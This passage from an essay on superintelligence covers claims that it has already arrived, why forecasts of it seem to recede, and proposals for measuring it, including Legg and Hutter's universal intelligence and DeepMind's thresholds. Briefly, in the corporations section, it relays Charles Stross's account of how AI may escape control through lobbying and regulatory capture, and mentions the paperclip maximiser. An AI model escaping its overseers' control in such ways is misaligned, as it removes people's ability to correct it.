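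The missing steps are a serious objection if he can name them. The resemblance to Christianity is a weaker one, because a prediction can appeal to people for religious reasons and still come true. Vinge had noted in 1998 that successful ideologies often present their goal as both good and inevitable, whether or not it is, and he admitted that the singularity appealed to him in this way. But he added that such claims are sometimes true, and that people had to watch how events unfolded.

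### "We missed it"

Some writers make Pierre's kind of argument in earnest. The American science fiction writer Terry Bisson wrote in a Postscripts magazine editorial that the singularity has already happened and "We missed it". His evidence is his mother's life. She was born in a small town in western Kentucky, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, when people lit their homes with fire and played sheet music for entertainment. She first heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a record that came by steamboat. Her life went on to include the telephone, Roosevelt on the radio, television, and a three-hour flight to her son's wedding in New York. She asked "What happened here?" when Bisson drove her round the town's neon-lit bypass near the end of her life, when her mind often wandered back to childhood.

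Bisson's test is whether a person dies in the world they were born into. His mother did not, but he thinks his own generation will. He argues that the curve of change began about five hundred years ago with print and the voyages to America, rose steeply around 1900, and is now flattening into an S. In his view, later inventions only refine earlier ones, as the iPod refined the wind-up gramophone.

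The first half of this is persuasive as a claim about transformation. The second half depends on his view that computers only store what people give them and "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". That view is hard to defend for systems that solve research-level mathematics problems, and without it he has much less reason to think the curve has reached its top.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi put the event earlier and gave more explicit criteria. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, identified the singularity with the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and said that it was over by the end of 1918. He called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but went through a checklist and ticked every item:

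- Technology grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate far ahead.
- Human life changes massively and disorientingly, including people's surroundings, ways of thinking and social organisation.
- The old constraints of space and time disappear.
- People embrace the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exerting control come into being. Shalizi names markets and modern bureaucracies.
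- Those systems have an implacable drive to expand and draw in more of the world.

The list is a good answer to anyone who defines the singularity by speed, upheaval or strangeness, because the nineteenth century had all three. It gives less support to Shalizi's dates. Most of the items, including exponential growth, remained true after 1918, and Bisson's mother met many of her wonders after Shalizi's singularity had ended. Conditions that can last two centuries describe an era more than a threshold. Meeting them once also doesn't rule out a second, larger upheaval of the same kind.

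The literary scholar Alan Jacobs admired Shalizi's post but disagreed with its conclusion. In The New Atlantis, he argued that if a singularity can happen unnoticed, or if people can debate whether it has happened, it cannot be the one its believers hope for. He wrote that the "unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," using the theological term for the final event of history.

This argument is strong as an account of what believers want. If it is also right about the singularity itself, then having to argue that the singularity has arrived shows that it hasn't. But the argument makes recognition part of the definition. Vinge did not, and he expected that some kinds of singularity might leave people arguing about whether they had happened. Public agreement is also a poor test because some people dispute nearly everything. In *Accelerando*, for example, Aineko's doubters would keep doubting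 however clever the cat became.

One of Jacobs's readers answered him by quoting Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge wrote that without superhumanity "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is the better objection to both Bisson and Shalizi.

The future Bisson describes is much like Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams", in which the singularity fails to develop. Vinge thought people would probably regard it as a golden age, though it would also be "an end of progress". Bisson concluded from a similar slowing of progress that the singularity was complete. Vinge's definition requires a superhuman mind, so neither Bisson's mother nor the industrial revolution can be used to date the singularity.

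### Markets and corporations as superhuman minds

Several writers come close to saying that superintelligence has already arrived. In a 2017 talk, Charles Stross dated the development of artificial intelligence to "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844", by which he meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". The later date is when a British law let people register a company as a legal person separate from its members.

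Stross argues that corporations are artificial, have goals and act on them. They can replace any employee, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever its official purpose, a company has to bring in revenue or it will go bankrupt or be taken over by a bigger rival. Stross compares this to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that pursues its one goal until it has turned the solar system's metal into paperclips. He uses the history of companies to predict how AI may escape control. He says that companies lobby and bribe, industries capture the agencies that regulate them, and laws take effect too late. His example is the European rule on website cookies, which came into force in 2011, long after other ways of tracking people had spread.

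The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) made a related argument that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Starting from Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries, he argued that technology executives imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they run ruthless companies. A post on the Kottke blog, *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”*, summarises his conclusion that people have already built machines that lack remorse and insight and could destroy the world, and "we just call them corporations". The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, extends the idea to markets and state bureaucracies. He argues that these systems are both powerful and dangerous because they are enormous, impersonal and run by abstract rules, so the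 people caught up in them can neither understand them nor hold them to account.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected to Chiang's use of the comparison in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers", and that both might know what people value without caring about it, but he thought this likeness could not show that fears of AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, and nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and used AI only to illustrate them. That may be a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't answer Alexander's logical point. If corporations are dangerous optimisers, that is some reason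 to worry about more capable ones.

Whether corporations are superhuman depends mostly on the human baseline. A large manufacturer is superior to any one person, since no individual could design and build an airliner, but it has no such advantage over an equally large group of people, because until recently it consisted of such a group. Nick Bostrom's definition is harder for a company to meet, because it requires superiority in virtually all domains, and a company is good only at what its members have organised it to do. A company may also fail to use what its members know. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose employees all understand the value of offline friendships but have no incentive to act on it.

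Stross, Chiang and Shalizi all stop short of calling these systems superintelligent. Stross calls corporations AIs, not superintelligences, and he rejects the singularity as an explanation for what is happening. Chiang complains that companies lack insight, which he thinks a healthy mind needs, and he considers superintelligence "such a poorly defined notion" that one could imagine it taking almost any form. Shalizi writes that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and hesitates even over the word "drive". All three describe systems that have great power over people and do not care about them, which does not require outthinking anyone.

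*Accelerando* goes further than Stross's talk, because in the novel companies stop depending on human employees. Amber remarks that most companies are now software, and the narrator lists "slyly self-aware financial instruments" among the solar system's new inhabitants. According to a commenter on Slate Star Codex, the Vile Offspring, the posthuman minds that finally drive humanity out of the inner solar system, descend from trading systems. In his talk, Stross observed that real companies relied entirely on people to run their internal operations for their first century and a half, and are now automating them faster and faster. A fully automated company would no longer be slow, and nobody could dismiss its abilities as those of its employees.

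## Why does superintelligence always seem to be just ahead?

Since the 1960s, many people have expected superhuman machines within a few decades, and several of their deadlines have passed. Three habits help explain why the threshold still seems just ahead. People extrapolate dates from growth curves that look steepest at the present, stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it, and tend to predict dates about twenty years away.

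### The shape of the curve

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology grows exponentially and will bring about a singularity around the middle of this century. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objected in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chart of exponential growth rises almost vertically at its right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. Somebody who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. If the chart is extended by a few decades, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the new edge.

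The mathematics is short. Let x(t) = e^(rt), and end the chart at a date T. The height of the curve s years before the end, as a fraction of its final height, is

x(T − s) / x(T) = e^(r(T − s)) / e^(rT) = e^(−rs).

An exponential curve scaled to fit the page looks the same whatever year the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every two years, its value ten years before the end of the chart is 1/32 of its final value, whether the chart ends in 1990 or 2026. Kelly called the singularity a "phantom" for this reason.

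His argument does not apply to hyperbolic growth (dx/dt = kx²), which, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite on a fixed date. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.05 per year, the solution x(t) = 1/(1 − kt) becomes infinite in year 20, after doublings that take ten years, five, two and a half and so on. The time left is always twice the current doubling time, so observers in year 0 and year 15 will both calculate year 20.

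World population once seemed to follow a hyperbolic curve. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to nearly 2,000 years of estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, they chose Friday 13 November as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Unlike Kelly's phantom, their date did not move with the observer. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

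The formula remained fairly accurate until about 1993, but by then people were having fewer children. It gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the real number. When the day came last month, the population was a little over 8 billion. A hyperbolic curve can therefore give the same definite date for centuries and still be wrong, because the prediction depends on the process behind the curve continuing.

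Nobody knows whether AI will follow such a curve. Genewein and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with suggesting in 1985 that self-improving AI might grow hyperbolically, and they call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects progress to look exponential until AI is close to taking over all programming, and then to speed up further. If that is right, we can learn little from today's data about when growth will blow up, even if it eventually does.

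Kelly's argument does not apply to a fixed threshold, because an exponential curve reaches a given level on the same date wherever the chart ends. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simple calculation to estimate when AI will reach one such threshold, the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that AI already makes programmers at such companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the threshold corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Any of the three estimates could be badly off.

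### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but thought that Kelly had drawn the wrong conclusion. The growth of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 mattered only to a few thousand scientists. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both periods took three doublings and have the same shape on the curve, but the second changed far more people's lives.

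This reply is good because it compares the curve with something outside it. The world's population does not double every year, so a network that does will eventually reach a large share of it. Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's functions, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, provides a similar fixed level for comparison.

Kelly's objection applies more strongly to Kurzweil's definition of the singularity. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on LessWrong, quotes it as a future period when technological change will be so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil does not say how rapid the change has to be. People in most recent generations could have said that change was faster than ever and that life would not go back to how it was, so each of those generations could have placed the singularity in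 its own near future.

Kelly and Kurzweil also argued about a chart. Kurzweil had plotted major events in the history of life and technology with time on a logarithmic scale, counting back from the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present day, which made it seem to show a singularity happening now. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right. On such an axis, the distance from a million years ago to 100,000 years ago is the same as the distance from ten years ago to one year ago, so the recent past takes up unlimited space and the line approaches the present whatever the events are. Kelly had made nearly the same point. Kurzweil took the chart to show only that the pace of such events had increased.

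Kurzweil added that "singularity" was meant to suggest the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than infinity. The comparison may support Kelly's view more than Kurzweil's. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, points out that the horizon always appears further down to somebody falling into a black hole.

Kelly also questioned whether people can make a mind more intelligent than their own. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, he wrote, but it cannot make a mind smarter than itself, and people may not be able to either. Or they might make one such mind and find that it could not make the next. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the hands to develop technology, whereas people were already simulating parts of the brain. He expected them to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, a period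 that has now passed. AI has advanced mainly by other methods, so its progress weakens Kelly's doubt but does not confirm Kurzweil's forecast.

### Can anyone see it from within?

Kelly thought a real change was under way, but that people living through it would not perceive it. He retold a friend's story about cavemen chewing meat around a fire. One of them notices that they are talking to each other with words, and the others have no idea what he means. When Kelly described this to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she compared it to waking up, which people understand only once they are awake.

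*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to a 2008 essay by Kelly, quotes his prediction that the singularity will be "constantly retreating" until one day people realise that it has already happened. Kelly argued that intelligence alone does not solve problems, because experiments take time however clever the scientist is. Superhuman AI would therefore arrive without the immortality and nanotechnology that people had expected, so they would conclude that it had not arrived. They would recognise it only much later, by benefits that nobody had foreseen.

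*Think Twice* argues that superhuman researchers could choose better experiments, learn more from each one and run thousands at once. It cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up sharply, since radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all appeared within about six years. But even if the effects of superintelligence lag the ability by only six years, anyone who waits for the effects will spend those years saying that superintelligence is still ahead.

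The broader claim that nobody can see a transition from within seems too strong. Parents rarely notice the day a child outgrows them, but pencil marks on a door frame show roughly when it happened. Kelly's cavemen had not agreed beforehand on what would count as talking. His story is a reason to distrust the impression that nothing much has happened yet, and a better reason to write down the criteria for superintelligence in advance.

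### Once a machine can do it

Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck described the same habit in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play draughts well, critics answered that this was not really thinking. People now call this the AI effect. If Tesler's remark were a definition, intelligent machines would be logically impossible, because anything a machine did would no longer count as intelligence.

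There are many examples:

- In 1961 James Slagle's program SAINT solved calculus problems about as well as a good first-year university student. Students now treat symbolic integration as a function of their calculators.
- In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In the early 1990s, as *Kurzweil’s The Singularity is Near*, a review of the book, recalls, Garry Kasparov was still disparaging chess programs. By the time Deep Blue beat him in 1997, Hofstadter had decided that chess required less thought than he had supposed.
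- In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30 per cent of judges in a five-minute typed conversation. In a 2025 experiment with five-minute conversations, judges who talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 side by side picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Few people concluded that it was as intelligent as a person.

Some of these changes of mind were justified. Chess seemed a good measure of intelligence because people need to plan, concentrate and learn to play it well, and these abilities are useful elsewhere. But Deep Blue won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. This showed that a machine could play superb chess without those other abilities, so chess was a poor test of them. Turing's test is also a poor measure if a program can pass it by imitating the manner of a casual conversation.

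A new standard is harder to defend if nobody thought of it until a machine had met the old one, or if most people would fail it. The objection that chess is too narrow a test is easier to defend because someone could already have raised it in 1950. A critic who denies that a program understands poetry because it sometimes misreads a line is using a standard that most readers would also fail.

The AI effect is less of a problem for Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than for the everyday word "intelligence". Deep Blue never met his definition, so nobody had to change it in 1997. But the effect could still cause trouble because the definition covers "virtually all domains of interest". If people lose interest in each domain once machines excel at it, the remaining domains will always be ones where humans lead, and no machine will ever qualify. The human baseline can also rise as people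 get better tools. The threshold sometimes falls instead, as when executives call the systems they already sell superintelligent.

### The record of predictions

In 1965, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That year, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both were wrong about the date. In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty, so a forecast can be badly wrong about timing and still describe something that happens.

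A few famous failures do not show how people usually predict AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions made since 1950, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. He and Kaj Sotala then tested two popular theories.

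One was the Maes–Garreau law, which Kelly had formulated in 2007. It states that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of it, so they rejected the law. The other theory was that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. A date like that makes the work sound relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong for most of a career. They found some support for this theory. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

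The conclusion about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each person reached the prediction, and its "expert authority" category roughly meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields and found clear differences. Among researchers working on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The overall figure was 36 per cent, so there was still a preference for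 that range.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed if it named 2005, but not if it named 2050. Failed predictions therefore mostly have short time horizons, whatever people were predicting at the time. If their horizons still resemble those of the whole set, the recent predictions in that set must have a different distribution of horizons from the old ones.

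AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates and survey results and adding some missing predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting 65 predictions. People who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long for AI as those who made them later. The correlation between a prediction's date and the number of years it looked ahead was only 0.13. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and the six from before 1980 all put AI less than the median of thirty years away.

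### A test for a receding date

People can measure whether the predicted date of superintelligence is receding by tracking how far it moves each calendar year. If forecasters move the date back by a full year every year, superintelligence stays just as far away, but if they move it back by less, it is getting closer. For example, an event that is twenty years away will arrive in forty years if its date slips by six months a year, and in twenty if the date stays the same.

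The definition has to stay the same throughout, or the test will measure changes in vocabulary. The test also measures forecasts, and forecasters may be stubborn or lazy. Vinge kept his outer limit of 2030 from 1993 onwards, and The New Republic's *The Prophet* finds Kurzweil's 2024 book more confident than ever about the mid-century date he gave in 2005. Neither date receded, but an author can keep a date for decades without good evidence for it.

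The AI Impacts data suggest the opposite pattern. If people before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, the date they predicted moved later by roughly a year per year. This can happen even when forecasters are not failing to learn. Suppose AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then about half, and if it doesn't, the chance for the next twenty is still about half. Someone who held this view would say "twenty years" in both 1990 and 2010 without being biased, and AI could still arrive in 2011.

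Forecasters who revise their estimates often make better test cases. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The group sets a high bar for AGI, which must match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Median year for AGI | Approximate years ahead |
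|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 |

The early figures are rough, because the group inferred the first two medians from the probabilities he gave for 2040 and the third was for a "point of no return". But the predicted date moved about forty years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022. It then moved later by slightly more than a year per year, and by January 2026 he expected AGI to be as far away as he had three years before. A critic who looked only at those three years could say that it was always five years off. About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few years of one person's forecasts are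 evidently too short a record for the test.

Another way to apply it is to compare events with a detailed forecast. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI progress stage by stage, and it has since tracked how quickly those stages are being reached. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. At 75 per cent, each year brings nine months of the progress described, so a forecaster who kept expecting full speed from then on would have to move the date back by three months a year. The date would have to slip by twelve months a year for the threshold to stay equally far ahead.

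## How have researchers tried to make superintelligence measurable?

Researchers have tried to make superintelligence measurable in two ways. Some define a scale of intelligence without reference to people, which avoids disputes over the human baseline but leaves no obvious place to set the threshold. Others specify which people a machine has to outperform, and then have to decide how many people to include, how much time they get and which tools they may use. Google DeepMind has proposed the most carefully defined threshold so far, but nobody can directly test whether a system meets it.

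### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale of intelligence that does not use humans as its reference point. Legg co-founded DeepMind three years later. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the two had surveyed some 70 informal definitions and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

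An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

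Their formula adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
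- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave the simple ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

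The weighting strongly favours generalists. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earns 0.5, 0.4 and 0 scores 0.075, about 77 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

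The scores form a continuum. A program that acts at random scores near the bottom. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A continuous score shows small improvements that a pass-or-fail test like Turing's misses, but the scale has no natural threshold for superintelligence.

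Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score on this scale, which made it hard to use the human score as the threshold for superintelligence. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. A machine could therefore score above humans and still be of little use.

Nobody can calculate the score either. Finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop (the halting problem). *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation of the measure. Legg and Hutter accepted it because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared their definition to that of randomness. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random,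 but mathematicians do not redefine randomness as passing such checks.

That defence works against the complaint about computation, but the choice of reference computer is a harder problem. Switching to another computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Switching between two reasonable computers could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents.

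*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this objection and adds that simple environments dominate the score. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, which is very little space to describe a task like running a hospital.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as informal background to their own definition. They mention that one could restrict it to tasks "of current and future human interest". This would make the score more relevant, but someone would then have to decide which tasks those are.

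### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, published *Levels of AGI*. It rates systems on performance, which is how well they do compared with people, and generality, which is whether they do so on a narrow or wide range of tasks.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
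| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Morris and her colleagues put AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish at the narrow version of level 5, so by their scale superhuman AI already existed in 2023. They reserved "artificial superintelligence" for the general version, which no system had reached. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that a general system does not need a body, but must handle both cognitive tasks, such as arithmetic, and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask a person for clarification.

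Morris and her colleagues compare a system only with skilled adults, so they judge its English writing against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI threshold with the "Competent" level on this 2023 scale, but describe it as median human performance, which can be a much lower standard. The median human cannot translate Finnish into Korean at all, so almost any translation program would meet their description. To reach "Competent" on the 2023 scale, the program would have to match the median translator.

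Level 5, the top level, is difficult to establish by sampling. If a machine beats 300 randomly chosen translators, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all translators are better. That supports a claim to level 4. To support a claim to level 5, testers would have to find the best translators in the world, and they could still miss someone. Because the scale ends at level 5, a machine that narrowly beats the best person also gets the same rating as one that is better by an enormous margin, although Bostrom's definition requires a large margin.

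The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the other dimension in 2025 because it allows only two values. A program that has mastered one game and one that has mastered half of all office work could both count as "narrow". They proposed five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. This describes jagged systems better, but it creates more boundaries to argue over.

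### Ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar in their Google DeepMind report, which they published in June 2026 and have since revised. They require a superintelligence to be able to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to be able to do so across virtually all domains of human activity.

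The 20,000 human experts together put in 200,000 years of work. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They measure the AI against a group because one AI system may consist of many copies.

The definition allows for the fact that more people do not always produce better work. It compares a system with the best that a large group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. That probably means a big organisation for designing an aircraft, but it may mean just one poet among the 20,000 experts for writing a sonnet.

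The year 2010 is included because human ability depends on tools and education, both of which keep improving. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people who may use any technology they can build can pass any test by first building a superintelligence to do the task.

If people can use a machine as one of their tools, their best work will always be at least as good as the machine's, because they can hand it the task and submit its answer. The machine can then never outperform them, however intelligent it becomes. A test of superintelligence therefore has to exclude the machine from the tools people may use, and a simple way to do that is to allow only tools that were available at a date before the machine existed.

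The experts may still invent things during their ten years. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group of this size, starting from 2010, could not build a superintelligence in that time. But it could build many other things, which makes the standard harder to meet than it looks. At chess, the experts could spend the decade improving a 2010 program that already played better than any person, roughly as programmers did between 2010 and 2020. A machine could therefore beat every human at chess and still not clearly meet the standard for chess.

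Defining superintelligence as the point at which adding humans no longer improves the result would avoid the frozen date. Testers could compare the machine alone with the machine plus people, without having to imagine a world that lacks recent technology.

But people can stop being useful to a machine long before it is far beyond them. A program only slightly better than its users may do worse whenever they overrule it. People might also remain useful to a vastly superior machine, for instance because it needs them to tell it what they want. The comparison measures whether people have anything to add, which is important economically but a poor guide to how intelligent the machine is.

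Genewein and colleagues also discuss a system that performs at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks, but never above it. They write that this would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. No person is at once a good cardiologist, tax lawyer and structural engineer, so such a system would be superhuman in breadth even though a specialist in each task could match it. If this counts as superintelligence, the word covers both a machine that only equals individual experts in their own fields and a machine that outperforms an entire research field. Genewein and colleagues decided that their report did not need finer distinctions, but anyone who wants to date the arrival of superintelligence would need them.

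Their bar has practical weaknesses too:

- **Nobody can observe the human side.** Experts today cannot forget what they have learned since 2010, and no one is going to isolate 20,000 of them for a decade. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition leads to "completely impractical benchmarks".
- **The machine's costs have no limit.** The definition fixes the people's number, time and tools, but a system could qualify while using a country's entire electricity supply.
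- **Some tasks leave no room for improvement.** Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better against such an opponent. "Virtually all tasks" has to mean tasks at which experts still fall short.
- **Ordinary use would not reveal a superintelligence.** Genewein and colleagues ask whether people would recognise one if somebody handed it to them, and answer that they certainly would not if they gave it only mundane tasks.

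Machines can compete against each other instead, which is how people now rank chess programs. These contests remain informative beyond the human level, but they show only which machine is stronger, not how either would compare with the imaginary experts of 2010.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that limits the machine's knowledge instead of people's tools. In 2025 he asked whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said that it clearly could not yet. Researchers could at least attempt this test, because removing later physics from a training set is easier than making people forget it. But the test covers one discovery in one field, and a system might pass it while failing at much of what experts do every day.

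### A margin over expert teams

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. Chojecki (2025) borrows the idea to rank AI systems in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The scale runs from level 0 (scripted office automation) through level 4 (full AGI) to level 5 (superintelligence).

The human opponents are teams of experts who work on the same tasks under the same limits. Chojecki groups the tasks into families, each with at least five tasks, and calculates a standardised margin for each family:

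m = (machine's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman if m reaches a threshold. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2, which is roughly the usual 95 per cent standard in statistics. Coverage is the share of families that count as superhuman.

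A machine whose margin is high enough in nineteen of twenty families has a coverage of 0.95, exactly the minimum for superintelligence. It still fails, because the same rule also requires every family to reach the threshold, which makes the rule a dominance definition. Chojecki notes that this requirement forces coverage to be 1 and keeps the figure of 0.95 only "as a reminder".

The margin has a more serious problem, which some invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1 make visible:

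| Tasks in the family | Machine's average lead | Standard deviation of differences | Standard error | Margin | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 1.0 | No |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.134 | 1.5 | No |

The machine's lead is the same in the top three rows, and only the number of tasks changes. In the bottom row its lead is ten times as large, but it fails because there are too few tasks. The margin measures how confident a tester can be that the machine is ahead, so even a trivial lead will pass with enough tasks. Requiring a minimum lead would solve this, as would dividing the lead by the standard deviation itself, which does not shrink as testers add tasks.

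Beating the experts is one of six conditions. The machine must also improve itself at a steady or accelerating rate in at least 80 per cent of the families, keep acquiring new tools, coordinate well with other agents and deliver its work cheaply. The price limits make the comparison fairer than it would be if the machine had unlimited computing power. But the conditions on self-improvement require the machine to change as well as to be capable, so one that outthought everyone but never changed would meet Bostrom's definition and fail this one.

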